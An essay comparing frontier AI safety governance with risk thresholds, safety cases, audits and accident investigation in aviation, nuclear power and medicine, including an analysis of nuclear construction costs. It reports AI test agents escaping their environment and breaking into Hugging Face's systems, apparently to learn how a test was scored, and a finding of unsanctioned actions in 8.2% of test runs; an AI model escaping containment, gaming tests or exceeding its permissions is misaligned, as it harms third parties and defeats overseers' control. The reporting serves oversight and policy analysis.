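Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety science. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of Three Mile Island. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it was shut because of an indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. A misleading reading on another instrument made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each mistake was minor and made sense to the operators.

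Perrow thought that accidents of this kind are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, somebody can reschedule the class. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

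Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed after studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. The group spent time with air traffic controllers, nuclear plant staff and American aircraft carrier crews. They found constant training, people who checked each other's work, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor's superiors commended him.

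The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. No weapon ever exploded by accident, as the Berkeley researchers might have expected. But Sagan found so many close calls, some caused by safety devices, that he mostly sided with Perrow.

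Unlike Perrow, Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually known beforehand, and that managers failed to act on them because of cost, haste or a dislike of bad news. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, some engineers knew that cold weather could damage its seals. If most disasters are like this one, organisations can prevent more of them than Perrow thought.

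Fleets of AI agents have both of Perrow's properties. Ten agents that can all message each other form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. One agent's mistake can become another's instruction within seconds. The fleet can do damage even if every agent does its own task correctly, so a good test score for the model does not show that the fleet is safe. Kroll and colleagues criticize the AI industry's reliance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's performance, for the same reason.

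A developer can loosen the coupling by making agents wait for approval before they do anything irreversible, limiting how many may communicate, or installing an automatic cut-off, as stock exchanges did after computer trading helped cause a sudden crash in 2010. Each measure slows the fleet of agents, and much of the fleet's usefulness comes from its speed.

The Berkeley research suggests other measures, but few AI companies have the conditions that made them work. Carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas people who supervise AI agents may get a new model before they have learned how the old one behaves. Checking also works best when the checkers make different mistakes, and ten copies of a model that review each other's work may all miss the same error. However, a company could give any employee the authority to stop a fleet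 of agents, and reward those who use it, without any new technology or law.

### What a review of the nuclear comparison found

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between countries, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Most of the differences they identify between AI and nuclear technology concern control. Inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development whereas governments led work on the bomb, and no disaster like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger from AI is real.

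Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, discuss ambitious proposals more easily, and learn from policies that failed. One of these was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused it because, according to one of the works she reviews, it thought the plan would preserve America's lead.

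Whether AI developers should follow nuclear safety rules depends much more on how similar the technologies are than on these uses. The works on domestic regulation, a fairly new group, are optimistic about adapting such rules. Several recommend a single regulator with the power to audit developers, and one would require developers to show that risks stay below preset limits. But Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so researchers who had looked at reactors and found nothing worth copying were less likely to appear in her sample.

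## What other industries require and what AI developers do

One work in Hatz's review proposes requiring AI developers to show that risks stay below preset limits. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine come closer to this arrangement than AI does, though none follows it exactly. The table uses American rules except where it mentions the European Union (EU), and describes AI as of the end of 2026.

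| | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | About 1 in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition | Goals per reactor-year: core damage below 1 in 10,000, large release below 1 in 1,000,000 | No single number; benefits must outweigh risks | Levels of dangerous ability that each company defines |
| Who must prove what | Manufacturer shows that the design meets the rules | Operator shows that the plant meets the rules | Company shows that the drug is safe and works | Company assesses its own model; nobody has to approve it before release |
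| Who checks | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through manufacturers' staff | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with inspectors at every plant | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Company staff and outside testers; the EU's AI Office |
| Duty to report incidents | Immediately after an accident | Within 1 to 8 hours for listed events | Within 15 days in trials, 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Up to 15 days in California and under the EU's code of practice |
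| Who investigates | National Transportation Safety Board | NRC | Company and FDA | Company, and outsiders to whom it gives access |
| Who can stop the product | FAA | NRC | FDA | Company; in the EU, also the European Commission |
| Share of effort spent on verification | No agreed figure | No agreed figure | Very roughly two-thirds of development spending | Unknown; Jensen Huang says most labs put 80% into capability |

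Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation all divide responsibility for safety in the same way. A government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, the maker shows that its product is safe enough, and inspectors keep checking. The paper found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves. New laws have since partly changed this, but it still describes the United States fairly well.

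### What the numbers mean

The American aviation rule requires that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure. The rule gives no number, but the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for manufacturers, interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is about one in ten million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one in 100,000 for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins.

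British regulators arrived at the billion while they were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

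10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The allowed chance of losing the aircraft is therefore one in a billion from any single cause and one in ten million from all causes combined.

A calculated failure rate is a prediction, and it can be badly wrong. Boeing calculated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted one. The FAA grounded the aircraft for about three months. In its guidance, the FAA warns manufacturers that a good calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

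The nuclear figures have a weaker legal status. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records two benchmarks for each year that a reactor operates: a chance of core damage below one in 10,000, and a chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. With about 94 American reactors, the first would allow roughly one damaged core a century. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and the NRC later told its staff to make clear that the goals were "goals" and not limits. An operator keeps its licence by obeying detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. Behrens and Özcan, however, describe the figures as requirements that operators must meet.

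The NRC never settled on a definition of "large release", either. Its staff tried defining it as a release that could kill at least one person near the plant, but found that limiting the chance of such a release to one in a million would be far stricter than the health objectives the limit was supposed to represent. Under those objectives, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. The commissioners let the staff give up in 1993. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI companies leave "large-scale catastrophe" undefined. The NRC also left a central term undefined, but it had published health objectives to fall back on.

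The FDA has no general limit on risk. It accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill, because the cancer patient has more to gain.

AI companies set thresholds based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, rather than on how likely it is that anyone will come to harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous models, has levels called "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's framework has "Critical Capability Levels". A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks, and it released the model that month with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. That may have been a sound decision, since good safeguards can make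 the risk from a dangerous ability small. But a capability level, unlike the aviation figure, doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place.

### Who has to show what

A manufacturer could not confirm the aviation figure by flight testing alone. Zero failures in 30,000 trials supports a rate below one in 10,000, and by the same rule the manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The FAA relies mostly on design and analysis, backed by tests. Designers add independent backups so that no single fault is fatal, then work out which combinations of faults could be fatal.

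For complex systems, where engineers cannot test every possible state, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the manufacturer writes down what each part must do, checks that the list is complete, and verifies at every stage that the design meets it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires records tracing this work through the software's whole life, so that American and European authorities can audit it.

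Drug companies depend heavily on trials. A company must send the FDA animal data before it gives a new drug to people. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, the university's researchers cannot recruit anyone until 30 days after the FDA receives the application or until they have met the agency's requests. Phase 1 tests the dose and basic safety on 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs go on to the next phase. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and about 30% go on, according to study notes from Achievable. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 participants, and 25 to 30% of drugs move on, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. Multiplied together, these rates mean that only five or six of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

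Even then, rare dangers can go undetected. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of producing at least one case. Testing therefore continues after approval in Phase 4, with several thousand more volunteers. The FDA accepts that some dangers will appear only in ordinary use, but a drug has to pass the earlier phases before the company can sell it.

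A frontier AI developer chooses its own tests and reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with a new model. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. These statements can both be true, and Anthropic was candid in publishing the first. However, it had defined the threshold, chosen the tests and made the judgement itself.

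*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the best practice reached only the first level, and the two highest were not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI and so have an interest in more auditing, but the weakness they describe is real. Companies usually give outsiders access under private contracts and can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published.

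### Safety cases on paper

Some AI companies have adopted the safety case, which British regulators introduced for nuclear power in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention it in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has written sample safety cases. The main criticism, from safety engineers, is that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method.

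Feakins and colleagues give an example from one of these samples, in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results. A safety engineer would also want an argument for why these tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and why the result should hold outside the laboratory. Without that reasoning, a reader cannot tell what would make the claim false.

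They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage can create a danger at another. A developer that filters weapons research out of its training data may need only weaker safeguards later. Choosing a design whose reasoning is hard to read may remove a way of monitoring the model. Engineers who start the safety case during design can still change the design if the argument fails.

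Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case for a conclusion encourages bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They add that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what the company wants to hear.

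People have died because of paper safety even in an industry with long experience of safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, finished the year before, had left about 40% of the listed hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. His findings support Greenblatt's worry as much as they support Feakins and colleagues. A better method helps only if the people writing the safety case are willing to find that the system is unsafe.

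### What the law asks of AI developers

The most demanding AI law is the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the same threshold Anthropic chose for its American proposal. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

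The act does not require approval before release. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, but each company writes its own criteria. European law has therefore brought AI closer to aviation in who can stop a product, but much less so in who decides how much risk is acceptable.

American law on AI safety comes mostly from the states. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has gone further with a law requiring audits. An audit can usefully establish whether a company kept its commitments, but if the company wrote those commitments itself, it may pass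 only because they were easy to meet.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation and no legal force. AP reported that the six companies whose executives signed it agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Airlines and reactor operators have all of these, plus a regulator that can shut them down.

Courts may demand more than either the accord or the states do. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner negligent because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be liable for leaving out a sensible precaution even if all its rivals left it out. Courts might then use voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but they would usually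 rule only after the damage was done, as with gold mining in California.

### How much effort goes into checking

According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Jensen Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. Huang expects the labs' balance to flip.

Both figures are Huang's own estimates, and nobody has published accounts to check them against. The comparison is also a little unfair to the labs. Chip designers can verify a design against a written specification before manufacturing, and a fault in a finished chip is very expensive to correct. AI developers have no such specification for a general-purpose model, and much of their work, such as training a model to follow instructions, serves both capability and safety. Huang also has a commercial interest in more evaluation.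 He told Klein that the computing power used for it could grow tenfold, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that would provide that power.

His ratio is still plausible for products that are hard to fix once people are using them. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and 43 of them concern verification. In medicine, the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a new drug costs companies about $1.4 billion in direct spending, including spending on drugs that fail, and that human trials account for 69% of it. Neither figure measures exactly what Huang meant, because objectives differ in how much work they take and trials also help find the right dose. But they suggest that in mature industries, checking a product can take more effort than inventing it.

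### Thirty thousand agents for a year

AI companies can run many copies of a model at once, so even a very small failure rate can produce frequent failures. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents all day, every day. In one year they work

30,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 million agent-hours

which is several times the number of hours that the world's jet airliners fly in a year. If a catastrophic failure happened once in a billion agent-hours, the company should expect

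263,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.26 a year

or about one every four years. The chance of at least one in any given year would be 23%.

Even this is too generous, because the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately. If the agents had 100 ways of causing a catastrophe, as the Concorde regulators assumed for aircraft, and each was just within the limit, the company should expect about 26 catastrophes a year. The overall limit of one in ten million flight hours applies to each aircraft, and the number of aircraft grows slowly, whereas a company can double its agents by renting more computers. A threshold for AI would therefore need to limit the risk from the whole fleet of agents over a year, as Buhl and colleagues' illustrative one-in-ten-million figure could, and not just the hourly risk from each agent.

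Measured behaviour looks far worse than these figures. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 4% to 15%.

The institute's 8.2% cannot be compared directly with aviation's one in a billion. The aviation figure is the rate per hour at which aircraft are lost. The institute counted test runs, which may last much less or much more than an hour, and it counted unauthorised actions, most of which need not hurt anyone. Testers also often choose situations in which a model is likely to misbehave, so their results do not show how often it misbehaves in ordinary work.

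The aviation number covers only equipment failures, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. An AI agent that takes a forbidden shortcut has made a bad decision with every part working, so its failure is more like a pilot's mistake than an equipment failure. Where the FAA cannot calculate a probability, it uses other methods. For evacuation equipment, for instance, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability, because too many things affect how an evacuation unfolds. A regulator could likewise require limits on AI agents' access and a reliable means of stopping them, without waiting for a credible failure rate.

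### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

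When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the inquiry. Congress separated the board from the FAA so that it could criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders, and the board can compel people to hand over evidence. Experts from the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts but do not write the conclusions. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The Department of Transportation then has 90 days to answer any recommendation the board makes to it.

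OpenAI and the outside researchers were quick by this standard, publishing their reports about six weeks after the attack. METR and Redwood also gave the public more than the company's own account. But neither had a legal right to OpenAI's records or staff, and nobody has to respond to their recommendations. OpenAI also had no legal duty to answer Helen Toner's request for more details. Senator Josh Hawley has opened his own inquiry, according to Axios, and Congress can demand documents. But a Senate committee has no permanent staff of crash investigators, and its hearings tend to focus on assigning blame.

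Air investigators avoid assigning blame. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies and crews less afraid to help. They also look beyond the immediate fault. Huang told Klein that the attack revealed two engineering problems, how to contain agents during tests and how to teach them which methods are off limits. An air investigator would also ask who approved the test, what warnings the staff had seen, why nobody stopped it sooner, and whether other companies run tests the same way.

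Current law probably did not require a report. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the attack took place during a test. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack hurt nobody. Aviation also collects information about harmless events. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Such a system is meant to record events like agents escaping from a test without hurting anyone.

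### Where other industries break their own rules

It is fairer to compare AI companies' practices with other industries' practices than with those industries' rules, which is the comparison critics often make. The NRC's rules, for instance, put the burden of proof on the operator, but at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio the regulator effectively carried it. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in practice demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act, and that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

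Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that Japanese regulators and companies had a habit of "strategic overlooking" before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, avoiding uncomfortable knowledge while they followed the formal procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the nuclear industry, objected that American risk assessments considered only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

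Many drug companies and universities have failed to meet even a simple duty to publish their trial results. American law requires them to post most results within a year of a trial's end. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,200 trials that were due to report and found in 2020 that only 41% had met the deadline and 36% had no results posted. The FDA could have fined the offenders more than $10,000 a day, but at that time it had never fined anyone.

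## Nuclear power: how safety rules raised costs

Critics of safety regulation often cite nuclear power. American utilities ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled more than a hundred of them. Those they finished usually cost far more than planned. In most industries, costs fall as builders gain experience. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that construction cost per unit of capacity instead more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

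Stricter safety rules caused some of this increase. It is much harder to say how much, because electricity demand, interest rates and construction management all changed in the same years.

### How a rule adds to the bill

An American utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. It could start building with a preliminary design, and regulators could change their requirements before granting the second licence.

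In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to separate or shield their cables, so that one fire could not disable both a safety system and its backup. Engineers could comply by changing the drawings before construction began, but in a half-built plant, workers had to pull out cables and reroute them through concrete walls.

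One change often led to others. A heavier pipe needed stronger supports, so engineers had to recalculate how the supports would behave in an earthquake, and electricians due to work in the same room had to wait. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen reported that new requirements in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the length of piping by 50%.

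Inspection and paperwork slowed the work further. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, the NRC's quality standards became more specific during the 1970s and covered steps such as pouring concrete and testing the steel bars that reinforce it. The agency also began stationing inspectors at the sites. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, builders had to document much more of their work. They might have to replace a part that lacked the right records, even if nothing was wrong with it.

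### What a delay costs

A utility borrows much of the money for a reactor years before it can sell any electricity, and it owes interest the whole time. Suppose it borrows $3 billion in equal instalments at the end of each year of construction and repays nothing until the reactor runs. If construction takes *n* years and the interest rate is *r*, the debt on completion, in billions of dollars, is

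*D* = (3/*n*) × [(1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1]/*r*

The table compares a six-year project with two delayed ones. In the last row, the company finishes on time but then waits four years for permission to start the reactor.

| Schedule | Debt at 5% interest | Debt at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years of construction | $3.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 12 years of construction | $4.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 6 years of construction, then 4 years idle | $4.1 billion | $5.6 billion |

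At 10% interest, the six extra years of construction add about $1.5 billion even if the company buys no more steel and pays no more wages. At 5% they add only $0.6 billion. It is therefore impossible to divide the extra cost neatly between slow regulators and high interest rates, because each makes the other more expensive. (High rates around 1980 partly reflected inflation, so the real burden was smaller than these sums suggest.)

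Leaving a finished reactor idle for four years costs more than taking six extra years to build it, because the company has already borrowed the full cost of construction. The owners of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire finished it in 1986 but could not run it at full power until 1990, mainly because officials in neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. The main owner went bankrupt in 1988. A regulator could avoid such losses without lowering any standard by settling disputes before the company spends its money.

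### "As low as reasonably achievable"

American rules allow a nuclear worker to receive up to 5 rem of radiation a year and a member of the public 0.1 rem. A whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem. Since the 1970s the NRC has also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the limits.

The principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. By a common estimate, each rem adds about 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so a dose of 5 rem adds 0.25 points to a worker's risk. Researchers can hardly detect so small an increase because about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, a figure David Brenner of Columbia University gives in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*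 (2026).

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), argues that the rule to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) can use up any saving. If "reasonable" means whatever the operator can afford, an engineer who invents a cheaper pump frees money for thicker shielding, which the regulator can then demand. Nuclear power would then never become much cheaper than its competitors, however good its engineers were. Plumer (2026) reports in *U.S. to Overhaul Radiation Safety Rules to Spur Nuclear Expansion* that regulators could sometimes order equipment that pushed doses far below the legal limits.

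Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks critics misunderstand the principle. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports his view that it allows trade-offs and does not require the lowest possible dose at any price. In its own analyses, the NRC valued each person-rem avoided (one person spared one rem) at $1,000 in 1975 and at about $5,200 by 2022. If a $1 million shield would spare 20 workers 0.1 rem each per year for 40 years, it would avoid 80 person-rem at $12,500 each, which is more than the benefit is worth by the NRC's figure. This would still be true if the rest of the plant became cheaper.

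ALARA therefore uses up savings only where officials ignore such calculations. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the NRC now says the principle led to inconsistent practice, subjective enforcement and spending without meaningful safety benefits. The president had ordered the agency to reconsider ALARA, which gave it a reason to reach this view. But Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, also told Michigan Public that the principle had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

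Extra protection can do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing in an area with airborne radioactive material. The equipment slows the worker down and can cause heat stress, which may be more dangerous than the small dose the equipment prevents.

### How much of the increase came from safety

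Eash-Gates and colleagues first broke down the cost of a common Westinghouse reactor design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72% of the increase in cost. Some of that money went to engineers responding to new safety rules, but some went to ordinary planning and purchasing, so the 72% does not measure what safety cost.

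They then studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They used design drawings, labour records and patents to attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction. Research and redesign accounted for roughly another 30%, and most of the rest came from workers getting less done in ways that no rule directly required.

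The 30% figure is weak evidence of safety's share of rising nuclear costs overall, because the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The figure also leaves out some safety costs. For example, Westinghouse's newer containment cools itself by natural air flow, so it depends less on operators in an emergency, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted that change under research and redesign rather than safety.

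Data on labour productivity suggest that both safety rules and poor management raised costs. The rate at which American builders put materials in place fell by about 14% across the construction industry, but it fell five to six times as fast on nuclear sites. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that new safety requirements were a large part of the cause. But surveys of nuclear sites found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and workers at six plants attributed 27% of their lost time to missing materials and tools, which safety rules don't stop managers from ordering.

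Cohen put the effect of regulation much higher, concluding that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant after allowing for inflation. But he attributed nearly all the extra labour and time to regulators, so his figure included time lost to missing wrenches. The rules were probably one of the largest causes of the increase, but neither 30% nor a factor of four is a good estimate of their effect on the cost of a whole plant.

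### South Korea and the dispute over its costs

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and they fell steadily in South Korea. If safety rules or the technology itself made reactors expensive, costs should have risen in other countries too. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, which supports nuclear power.

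South Korea first imported large reactors that foreign companies had already developed, and a single state-controlled utility has designed, built and run its plants. Nordhaus concluded in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that policies and institutions drive nuclear costs more than the technology does. On this view, a country with better institutions could keep its reactors both safe and affordable.

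Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to both the data and the conclusion. Lovering and her co-authors had compared "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in one night, which leaves out interest, the cost that delays increase most. For France, Koomey and colleagues put the full construction cost at €106 billion, against the €73 billion that Lovering's team had used. They also pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit.

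South Korea's record is less reassuring on safety than on cost. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The authorities shut several reactors while workers replaced parts, and prosecutors charged about 100 people. South Korea may have built reactors cheaply because it repeated standard designs, but weak checking could also have kept the price down.

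The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida is a better example of low costs under strict rules. It was completed in six years, for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. It was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, and its owner had the same regulator as companies whose plants took twice as long. St. Lucie may have had unusual luck as well as good managers, so it proves little about the average plant. But it shows that the rules of the time did not make long delays inevitable.

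### Falling demand and poor management

Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs through stricter regulation and longer construction. But they think people exaggerate its importance, because 40% of nuclear plant cancellations came before it.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains many of those early cancellations. American consumption had grown by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth slowed to between 2 and 3%, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. Companies that had ordered reactors for the 1980s found that they would not need them until much later. Some deliberately slowed construction and paid more interest as a result. A study that attributes every long construction time to regulators will also count these delays as a cost of safety.

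Borrowing also became much more expensive. The rate that American banks charged their best business customers rose above 20% in 1980. High interest rates raise the cost of nuclear plants more than that of gas plants, because gas plants take less time to build and more of their cost is fuel.

Some utilities had little idea how to manage such large projects. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five reactors at once, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers designed earthquake supports for one reactor using the diagram of the other, which was its mirror image. The company discovered the mistake in 1981 and had to check and correct a great deal of work. The NRC suspended the plant's licence, which added to the delay, but it had good reason to do so.

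Many plants also lacked a standard design. Dozens of American utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers and hired different engineering firms to design the buildings around them. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose even among plants with the same reactor design. This was true for each of the four most common American designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, and an earlier study cited in their paper found that standardisation reduced costs in both the United States and France. Stable rules also help with standardisation, because a company cannot repeat a design if regulators keep changing what it must contain.

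### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

When nuclear plants aren't built, utilities often burn fossil fuels instead, and the air pollution can kill people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors produced by the number of deaths fossil fuels cause per unit of electricity, and assumed that coal would have supplied nearly all of the replacement power.

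The number of lives a reactor saves depends heavily on the assumption that it replaces coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, attributed about 25 deaths to each billion kilowatt-hours from coal in Europe and about 3 to each billion from natural gas. At those rates, a large reactor that produces 7.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year would save about 190 lives a year if it replaced coal, but only about 23 if it replaced gas. A modern coal plant with good filters would kill fewer people than these figures imply.

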